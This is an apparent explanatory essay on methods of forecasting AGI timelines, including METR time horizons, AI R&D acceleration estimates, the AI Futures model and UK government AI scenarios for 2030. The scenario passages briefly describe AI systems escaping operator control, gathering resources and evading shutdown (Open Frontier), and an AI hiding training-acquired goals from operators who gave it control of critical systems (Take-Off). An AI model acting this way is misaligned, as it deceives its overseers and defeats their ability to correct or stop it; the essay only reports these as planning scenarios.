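The experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging on short-term questions. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people online to predict ten things about the end of that month, such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. They randomly split people into three groups and offered the first prizes for accuracy (ordinary scoring) and the second prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (reciprocal scoring). They told the third that a lottery would decide the winners. On the main measure, where lower is better, the median person scored −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring but still beat the lottery.

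These questions would be settled in about four weeks, and participants could look up recent figures for most of them. They also had good reason to think that superforecasters would be nearly right. The experiment shows that people will work to match a skilled panel, but it doesn't show that they should do so for forecasts about 2045, because no group has a comparable record on 20-year questions about AI.

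A second study shows how skilled forecasters can agree and still be wrong. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 and how many lives each of 13 policies would save. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their pooled median for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000 deaths, but almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Ordinary scoring would have penalised these errors, though it might not have prevented them. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 would probably have scored lower than one who predicted 280,000 like the others.

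The participants mostly seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed a survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said their answers had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. But honest forecasters can still make the same errors when they rely on the same sources. The teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, just as AGI forecasters read the same benchmark results and one another's essays.

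An organiser could reduce the damage by asking each forecaster for their own probability and their prediction of the other team's median, and paying only for the second. Kofi could then write 80% and 60% and keep his full prize. He would earn nothing for the accuracy of the 80%, but he would no longer lose money by reporting it, and the organiser could use the gap between the two answers to decide whom to ask for reasons.

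## Extrapolating measured trends

A forecaster can measure how fast AI has improved and calculate when the same trend would reach AGI, instead of collecting people's judgements through surveys and panels. The calculation is easy, but its result depends on three choices: which quantity to follow, which curve to fit to it, and what level of it to treat as AGI.

Suppose a robot picked 100 strawberries an hour in 2022 and 400 in 2026, while a good human picker manages 3,200. If the robot's speed doubles every two years, it matches the human in 2032. If it gains 75 berries an hour every year, it takes until 2063. Both trends fit the two measurements exactly. The date also depends on what is measured. If only 50 of the robot's 400 berries are unbruised, and that number doubles every two years, the robot reaches 3,200 unbruised berries an hour in 2038. None of these dates accounts for the robot's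 price or whether it can work in the rain, so a farmer who needs a cheap robot that works in the rain could reasonably ignore all three.

### Biological anchors

For several years, the best-known extrapolation was based on computing power. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation that would take, so she based a range of guesses on biology.

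1. She estimated that a human brain performs around 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. She used six "anchors" to guess how much computation the training would need. The lowest starts from a human growing up. A brain running for 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. The highest, at about 10⁴¹, counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Three others start from the data that a brain-sized neural network would need, and the last from the information in the human genome.
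3. She gave the three neural-network anchors 65% of the weight, the genome and evolution 10% each, and the human lifetime 5%. The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low.
4. She forecast what developers could afford. Hardware would halve in price about every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to about 1% of a large country's GDP.

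A requirement in the middle of the range is 10³³ operations with 2020 algorithms. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, so the training would have cost $10¹⁶, over a hundred times the world's annual output. By 2040, hardware and algorithms would each have doubled in efficiency eight times, cutting the cost by a factor of 2¹⁶, or about 65,000, to $150 billion. Spending would have reached $180 billion by then, so a developer could afford it. If the requirement is 10³⁶ operations, the same calculation shows training becoming affordable in the early 2050s, even if spending stops growing in 2040.

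Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had decided that AI able to automate research would be enough. In a 2023 discussion, she estimated that nearly all remote jobs would be automated around 2036. By November 2026 she was working at METR. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year".

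The anchors let Cotra make a forecast at a time when AI systems were too weak for anyone to measure their progress towards general ability. But the lowest and highest anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the date depended largely on the weights she chose by her own judgement. The approach also assumes that training computation determines what an AI can do. The AI Futures Project, whose own model still uses computation, now calls this assumption "increasingly fraught".

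### Measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Forecasters now more often follow METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI is expected to succeed half the time.

METR gives software tasks to skilled people and records how long they take when they succeed. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and counts its successes. The AI usually does worse on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve:

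P(success on a task of length *t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, has a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.58, which means that doubling a task's length cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve puts the 99% horizon at about seven seconds. That figure comes from the far end of the curve and shouldn't be taken literally, but it does show how little can be inferred about reliability from a 50% horizon.

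*Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the first five horizons below. The last comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* (Faster, Please!).

| Model | Released or announced | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
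| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Roughly 16 hours |

Estimates of the horizon's doubling time differ mostly because they start from different years. From GPT-4 to o1, the horizon grew tenfold in 21 months, doubling every 6.3 months. From o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, it grew eighteenfold in 14 months, doubling every 3.4 months. METR's older estimate was seven months. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks, re-estimated 14 of its 33 models, and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland then settled on doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

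The latest measurements are the least certain. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had too few harder ones to find its limit. The doubling time since o1 was 4.8 months if the true figure was 5 hours, and 2.1 months if it was 66 hours. Lee points out that the apparent acceleration could therefore be a statistical artefact.

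METR can write longer tasks, but it must then pay people to spend weeks on each one. Some forecasters instead estimate the horizon from other tests. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Claude Mythos Preview's score on a broad capability index into a horizon of 87 hours, more than five times METR's figure. The conversion assumes that the old relationship between the index and the horizon still holds, which nobody can check without the longer tasks.

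### From 16 hours to a working year

The time needed to reach a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings:

months = doubling time × log₂(target / starting horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. A working year is 2,000 hours, which is 125 times 16 hours, or 7.0 doublings. The 80% rows start from the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for an early version of Claude Mythos.

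| Success | Start | Doubling time | To a working month | To a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 50% | 16 hours | 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 4 months | 23 months | 37 months |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 7 months | 40 months | 65 months |
| 50% | 16 hours | 4 months at first, each doubling 20% slower than the last | 17 months | 51 months |
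| 50% | 16 hours | 4 months at first, each doubling 10% faster than the last | 12 months | 21 months |

Extrapolations from April 2026 reach a working year between early 2028 and late 2031. Requiring 80% success adds 2.4 doublings, or nine to 17 months.

The last two rows show how the choice of curve affects the estimates. Both curves begin at the same pace, and their estimates differ by only five months for the working month but by two and a half years for the working year. In the last row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. No real quantity can grow like that, so anyone using such a curve has to decide where it stops being believable.

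A year-long horizon isn't AGI, since METR's tasks are about software. Forecasters disagree about how long a horizon is needed even to automate programming. In April 2026, Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary for fully automated coding from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time, that moves the forecast date for automated coding about six months earlier without any change in the trend. The AI Futures Project has since said it isn't clear that any finite horizon would be enough.

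Extrapolating a different quantity can change the forecast much more. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. It reports a 50% horizon of about three minutes for leading models such as GPT-5.5, with a doubling roughly every year since 2019. At that rate, models would need nearly 12 more doublings to reach a working month, which they would do in about 2038. AI systems normally write out their reasoning, so that date isn't a good forecast of what they will achieve. The result does show that much of the recent growth in horizons comes from how companies let models work through a problem.

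### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Extrapolating a constant doubling time assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue unchanged. If AI makes AI researchers faster, progress could speed up, and the better systems could then make researchers faster still.

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic looking for signs that AI development was accelerating. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's conclusions. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier pace, though it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

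The estimate of 1.9 depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of handling the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration.

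METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. But Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. Their finding can be true even if METR is right about training computation, because a company can hire more people and run more experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. The 80% estimate is therefore much less secure than the finding that the index sped up.

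Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who says the report "is missing too much", and Cotra also wants far more concrete evidence.

Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of its best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If that's true of coding, and coding takes up 40% of a research project, then coding shrinks to about 3% of the project's original time. The other work still takes 60%, so the whole project runs only 1.6 times as fast. METR also treats the polls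 as very weak evidence because staff answered with little effort. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its small sample and its framing.

Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become harder to run. One METR study found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this estimate was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to tell how long any one task took.

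Other evidence points to a smaller effect so far. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, says that OpenAI's version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate for the industry, which is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra.

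METR has tested how far AI agents can improve an AI training method on their own. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved gains of about 1% and 1.5%. Above a budget of at most $3,300, human work produced more improvement per dollar. The volunteers had already made the easy improvements, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to under two. Newer models might do better.

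### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project's forecast accounts for the feedback between AI capability and AI research. Its model estimates how much coding work people and AI agents can do together at each level of AI capability. More coding work speeds up research, which improves the software. Better software and more computing power then raise AI capability, and the model repeats the calculation. The model also includes research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run.

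The model's forecasts include three milestones relevant to AGI. An automated coder is an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that a company would choose over the best human research team working without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI, the closest of the three to AGI, matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

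Until August 2026, the model used METR's time horizons to define how capable an automated coder would have to be. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added AI companies' revenue and coding uplift (how many times faster AI makes programmers) as alternatives. They prefer uplift because it's clearer what level would mean that coding is automated.

The group also published a simple version of the uplift method. Kokotajlo's central guesses were that AI made programmers twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that uplift minus one doubled every five months. The method subtracts one because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

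| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Doublings to 20 times | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |

A large disagreement about AI's present usefulness therefore moves the date by less than three years. The doubling time matters just as much. If it were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's date would move to early 2030. He based the five-month figure partly on surveys, a kind of evidence METR distrusts, in which Anthropic's staff put their uplift at 1.25 and then, seven months later, at 4. Kokotajlo argues that the trend is still right if staff always exaggerate by the same amount. But staff who have just watched their tools improve could easily exaggerate more than before.

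All three methods gave similar dates for an automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. It's a weak reason, because the same people chose the parameters for each method and put them into the same model. They admit they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

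The group has changed its forecasts several times in a year. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and brought their medians for top-expert-dominating AI forward by about a year and a half. The dates moved slightly earlier again in August. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time that month, gave an automated coder a 60% chance by January 2030. The model's estimate was 70%, which he thought was too confident.

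METR's report led to a larger change. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the doubling, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of very rapid progress. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on most measures had been slower than in the scenario. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. Before the report, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

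Since August, these forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who accepts a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, would put the overall probability at 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. This correction is warranted because Anthropic's chief executive is calling for the industry to slow down.

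Some people who accept METR's findings do not accept the new date. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also asks why a report that largely confirmed what the companies had been saying should change anyone's mind so much. That is a fair question to ask a group that moved its forecast by more than a year based on one company's partly redacted data.

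### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, while real work often depends on other people and on changing goals. Naam argues that this makes METR's time horizon badly misleading. From the companies' own records, he estimates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Forecasts that convert capability scores into METR horizons give a horizon 33 times as long as his OpenAI estimate.

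Part of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who may never have seen the project before. Someone who knows the project well can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that counts as 16 hours on METR's scale might take them an hour and a half.

A 33-fold gap is also only five doublings, or 20 months at a four-month pace. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing, because real-world performance at OpenAI is improving much more slowly than forecast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures that can test this. Between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives the following horizons.

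| Success | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same data can support both sides of the argument. Measured by the length of tasks they complete with 50% success, OpenAI's agents have improved at nearly the pace that AI Futures assumes, and they would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month by about May 2029. At 80% success, they have barely improved, and the same extrapolation gives about 2041. This calculation is rough, since it uses only four percentages and the 80% horizons are much shorter than the two-to-eight-hour tasks used to estimate them, but it suggests that much of the disagreement is about which success rate matters.

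That depends on how easily people can check the work. A researcher who can check a result in a minute can run the task four times. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success and failures are independent, at least one of the four will succeed 94% of the time. Failures often won't be independent, since a model that misunderstands a task once may well do so again. When checking takes as long as doing the work, a 50% success rate is of little use.

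Success also varies by type of task. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. The company warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. If they now delegate harder tasks, the figures understate the improvement.

### How long the growth can last

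Even an accurately measured trend may not continue. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, explains why the recent pace could be temporary. Companies have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards success. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its training budget from 1% to 50% gets 50 times as much practice without spending more money. The share can then double only once more, and any growth beyond that requires a bigger budget.

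The post forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. AI Futures also expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow, but thinks that AI's help with research will more than make up for it. METR saw no sign that a bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Negele and colleagues also looked for limits on all three, and still found AGI in the near term plausible enough for European policymakers to take seriously.

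Another objection, which Cunningham and others raised in September 2026, is that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak. Suppose each doubling of AI's research ability doubles the effective research effort, and the next doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling needs three times as much work as the last, the following two take 18 months (12 × 3/2) and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI is helping more. If each needs only one and a half times as much work as the last, they take 9 and 6.75 months, and progress keeps accelerating.

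METR's finding fits either case, because AI can double the pace of research once without the pace continuing to rise. Further acceleration depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. If METR repeats its assessment in a year and finds Anthropic well above twice the old pace, the forecasts for 2027 and 2028 will look much stronger. If the pace is still about double, the table of constant doubling times will be the better guide.

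## Writing scenarios for governments

Some forecasters expect AI to outperform human researchers in 2027, and others think it will take decades. Governments have to approve long-term plans while that argument goes on. Scenario writers describe several possible futures instead of trying to settle the argument, and planners check how a policy would fare in each one.

### From a list of drivers to a few stories

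Suppose an education ministry is deciding whether to build a college for maths teachers. The college would open in 2030 and last 30 years.

1. The ministry's planners list the drivers, meaning anything that could change how many maths teachers the country needs. Their list includes pupil numbers, school budgets, how well AI can teach and what parents will accept.
2. They pick out the drivers that are both important and hard to predict, which scenario writers call critical uncertainties. Pupil numbers are important but fairly predictable, so every story can use the same figure.
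3. They give each uncertainty two opposite outcomes for 2040.
4. They write out every combination of outcomes. Three uncertainties give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8.
5. They discard the combinations that contradict themselves.
6. They choose a few of the rest that differ as much as possible and write a story about each.
7. They test the plan for the college against every story.

| AI can teach a class | Parents accept it | New teachers needed | Verdict |
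|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Few | Keep ("Empty Staffroom") |
| Yes | Yes | As many as now | Keep |
| Yes | No | Few | Discard, because parents insist on teachers |
| Yes | No | As many as now | Keep ("Parents' Veto") |
| No | Yes | Few | Discard, because nobody would be left to teach |
| No | Yes | As many as now | Keep |
| No | No | Few | Discard, for both reasons |
| No | No | As many as now | Keep ("Homework Helper") |

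The planners removed three of the eight combinations with two judgements, that schools can't manage with few new teachers if AI can't teach, and that they can't if parents won't let it. Ruling out one pair of outcomes always removes a quarter of the combinations, however many uncertainties there are. A few quick judgements can therefore determine which futures people read about, and those judgements can be wrong. For example, a budget crisis that doubled class sizes would leave schools hiring few teachers even if AI couldn't teach.

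Building the college would cost £200 million, but the ministry could instead rent a campus for £12 million a year and leave at any time. It would need the campus for only ten years in the Empty Staffroom scenario and for all 30 in the other two.

| Option | Empty Staffroom | Parents' Veto and Homework Helper |
|---|---|---|
| Build | £200 million | £200 million |
| Rent | £120 million | £360 million |

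The stories show how each option could go wrong, but they aren't enough to choose between the options. If *p* is the probability of Empty Staffroom, renting costs an average of 120*p* + 360(1 − *p*) million pounds, which is less than £200 million only when *p* is above two-thirds. The ministry needs to know whether *p* is above or below two-thirds, but it doesn't need an exact forecast.

The ministry could also look for a better option. Suppose that, for an extra £10 million, an architect could design the college so that the ministry could sell it as flats for £100 million after ten years. This design would cost £110 million in Empty Staffroom and £210 million in the other two stories. That is less than renting in all three, and at most £10 million more than the ordinary building. Finding an option like this is probably the best reason to write scenarios, and it requires no probabilities.

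### The UK government's five stories for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) applies the same method to AI policy in the UK. The office, which advises the government on science, wrote its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. It chose five critical uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It narrowed these to a shortlist of 13 by testing every outcome against every other. The experts then voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative.

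In the new edition, published in June 2026, the office kept these uncertainties and added a sixth. It separated job losses from adoption, because firms can use AI widely without replacing their staff. The office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties. "Access" covers how many companies and countries compete to build the best AI, and how easily everyone else can use it.

| | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
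|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Job displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The capability scores stand for three paths that AI could take by 2030.

- **Slowdown (score 1).** AI writes nearly all code and completes some digital tasks that would take an experienced person days. People are still better at strategy, negotiation and open-ended work. AI speeds up AI research but doesn't take it over.
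- **Continuation (score 3).** AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and can complete projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. It does much of the work of AI research, though shortages of computing power and good data limit the gains.
- **Take-off (score 5).** From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Automated AI research produces rapid further improvement, and decades of scientific breakthroughs arrive within years.

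The Government Office for Science defines AGI as human-level or higher performance across most cognitive tasks. By that definition, three of the office's five scenarios include AGI by 2030. The experts chose the scenarios for variety and the office gives no likelihoods, so this is not a 60% forecast. The office also advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, since the term has no agreed definition and AI could transform society before AGI arrives. That advice is sensible, but departments using the scenarios should still know that most of them assume AGI within four years.

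Progress in "Continuation" is slightly slower than in a simple extrapolation of METR's time horizons, which reaches month-long software tasks by August 2029 at the latest, even at an 80% success rate. The office has good reason to be cautious because METR's tasks are more structured than most office work.

Each story adds a different society to one of these paths.

In **Slow Burn**, the market for AI companies falls in 2028, which slows UK growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession. Legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition discourage firms from giving AI much freedom to act. Job losses are mostly limited to junior and routine roles.

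In **Open Frontier**, AI is equally capable, but models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones. Small firms benefit from cheap AI, but criminals can also use it to automate cyberattacks lasting weeks. Some AI systems escape their operators' control, gather resources and evade shutdown.

In **Augmented Growth**, laws, customs and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Firms use AI mainly to produce more rather than to cut staff, so unemployment stays stable and growth returns to the rates of the early 2000s.

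**Transformation Economy** has the same AI as Augmented Growth, but two American companies dominate the market and an AI worker costs much less than a person. Most firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely. Only half the workers they replace find new jobs, and unemployment rises to recession levels. People then spend less, which wipes out almost all the growth expected from AI.

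In **Take-Off**, the United States and China are in an AI arms race. The leading American system picked up goals during training that it hides from its operators, who have given it control of critical systems. The economy grows as fast as it did in the post-war boom, while unemployment rises above recession levels.

The contrast between Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy is the most useful part of the set. The AI is the same in both, so a finance ministry that knew exactly when AGI would arrive still wouldn't know which of the two to prepare for.

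The consistency checks leave a lot of room for judgement. In its notes on how the uncertainties affect each other, the Government Office for Science says that low international cooperation tends to reduce security, yet Transformation Economy scores 1 for cooperation and 4 for security. The office also says that people tend to use AI less when they consider it insecure, yet Take-Off scores 1 for security and 4 for adoption. The arms race explains the Take-Off scores well enough. The Transformation Economy scores are harder to defend, because the office itself writes that no country can guarantee security alone.

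The office also wants its scenarios to challenge policymakers, but they could cover a wider range of timelines. In Take-Off, AI overtakes human experts from 2029, whereas the AI Futures forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. None of the scenarios covers a deliberate slowdown, although the head of Anthropic has called for one. At the slow end, even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than that of 2026, so a department that wants to know what happens if progress stops will need another source, such as the Centre for Future Generations' scenario of a new AI winter.

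### What changed between the two editions

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is the first edition, dated January 2024 but not published until April 2025. The office wrote the scenarios quickly to inform an international AI safety summit in November 2023, and warned that parts of them might soon look out of date. The new edition keeps most of the themes but rewrites every story.

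| First edition | 2026 edition | Main change | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access rises and adoption falls from 2 to 1 | AI is unlikely to disappoint outright, because firms could find new uses for existing systems |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1 | The story should show a slowdown, and more of the benefits of open models |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5 | Widespread job losses require many firms to adopt AI |
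| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 and cooperation from 2 to 1 | The story absorbs the dangers of Unpredictable Advanced AI and puts the AI race at its centre |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Augmented Growth | An entirely new story | The old one overlapped with Knife's Edge, and the set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities |

The change to "Transformation Economy" corrects a flaw in the first edition, which gave "AI Disrupts the Workforce" the same adoption score as the "Wild West". The scenario therefore described AI disrupting employment without being unusually widespread.

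The Government Office for Science defines its capability scores relative to the AI of the day, so the same score stands for much better AI in 2026 than in 2023. Open Frontier has a lower score, but AI writes nearly all code in this "slow" scenario, which few people would have called slow progress in 2023. Comparing the two editions' scores therefore can't show whether the office has become more or less optimistic about AI.

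Augmented Growth, the most hopeful scenario in the new edition, departs from the first edition, which deliberately left out any largely favourable future. Most of the experts consulted for the first edition thought that a good outcome would require government action, and the scenarios had to exclude action by the UK government so that departments could test their own policies against them. According to the new edition, its scenarios still exclude UK policy, yet in Augmented Growth the Five Eyes countries, including the UK, agree on shared safety standards for AI. The scenario therefore seems to depend on the kind of government decision it was meant to leave open.

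### Testing a policy against the stories

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In a stress test, a department asks how a policy would perform in each scenario, who would gain or lose, and what would have to change. In backcasting, it chooses the future it wants for 2030 and works backwards to the steps that would lead there. In the third exercise, it adds a shock, such as a sudden worldwide agreement on safety standards, and looks for plans that would fail.

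The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios to its own work. It took advanced AI as given because it thought the important question was how the UK would use and govern the technology. So it used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It compared their effects on the health and care systems, patients, staff and equality, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others to check whether the results were believable.

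Leaving out the two slower scenarios saved work but removed an important test. Suppose the department were considering training fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read most scans soon. That plan would fail worst in Slow Burn, the scenario in which hospitals are slow to use AI in sensitive work. The decision to treat advanced AI as certain was a forecast, although nobody gave it a probability or had to defend it as one.

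### Official reports that look to 2045

The AI scenarios stop at 2030 because the office expected anything more detailed to become outdated quickly, though each ends with a short outlook to 2040. In Transformation Economy and Take-Off, for example, large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely by 2040. Defence planners look much further ahead because a warship ordered today may still be in service in the 2050s.

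For its 2014 report on the world to 2045, the Ministry of Defence started with trends such as population growth. Its staff projected them forward 30 years, worked out what might follow, and combined the results under 13 themes. They added short scenarios, alternative outcomes, and "shocks" that could overturn the main trends.

Projecting a trend over 30 years can produce very different numbers depending on the assumed growth curve. The ministry calculated that the world would have about 100 billion internet-connected devices by 2045 if the number kept rising on its current path. It preferred an exponential forecast of about 50 trillion, or roughly 5,500 for each of nine billion people.

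The report makes its most specific claim about machine intelligence in its chapter on education. It suggests that schools may come to concentrate on three things it found "difficult to envisage machines doing by 2045": developing new ideas, interacting empathetically with other people and taking responsibility. Twelve years later, the three parts of that claim have held up to different degrees.

- **New ideas.** The Government Office for Science reports that AI now outperforms PhD-level experts on some open-ended science questions. But answering a question isn't the same as thinking of a good one, and OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. The office's own stories differ on whether AI will produce important insights by 2030.
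- **Empathy.** This part has aged worst. A growing number of people turn to AI for emotional support, sometimes with serious harm. Whether the AI feels anything is a separate matter, because the ministry was writing about how machines would interact with people.
- **Responsibility.** This part has held up best, partly because it depends on law and custom. Even in Take-Off, people formally approve the major decisions, although they rarely understand what they are approving.

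The ministry rightly expected machines to take over jobs, and it warned that automation could cause mass unemployment and social unrest. But its experts were probably too confident about what would remain difficult for machines. Planners who used the report to decide what schools should teach in the 2040s would have had to revise the part about empathy within 12 years.

NATO's report on the years to 2045 mentions AGI but doesn't estimate when it will arrive. A planner who wants a date has to take one from a survey or a forecasting panel and add it to the report's forecast.

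### Stories that begin with AGI

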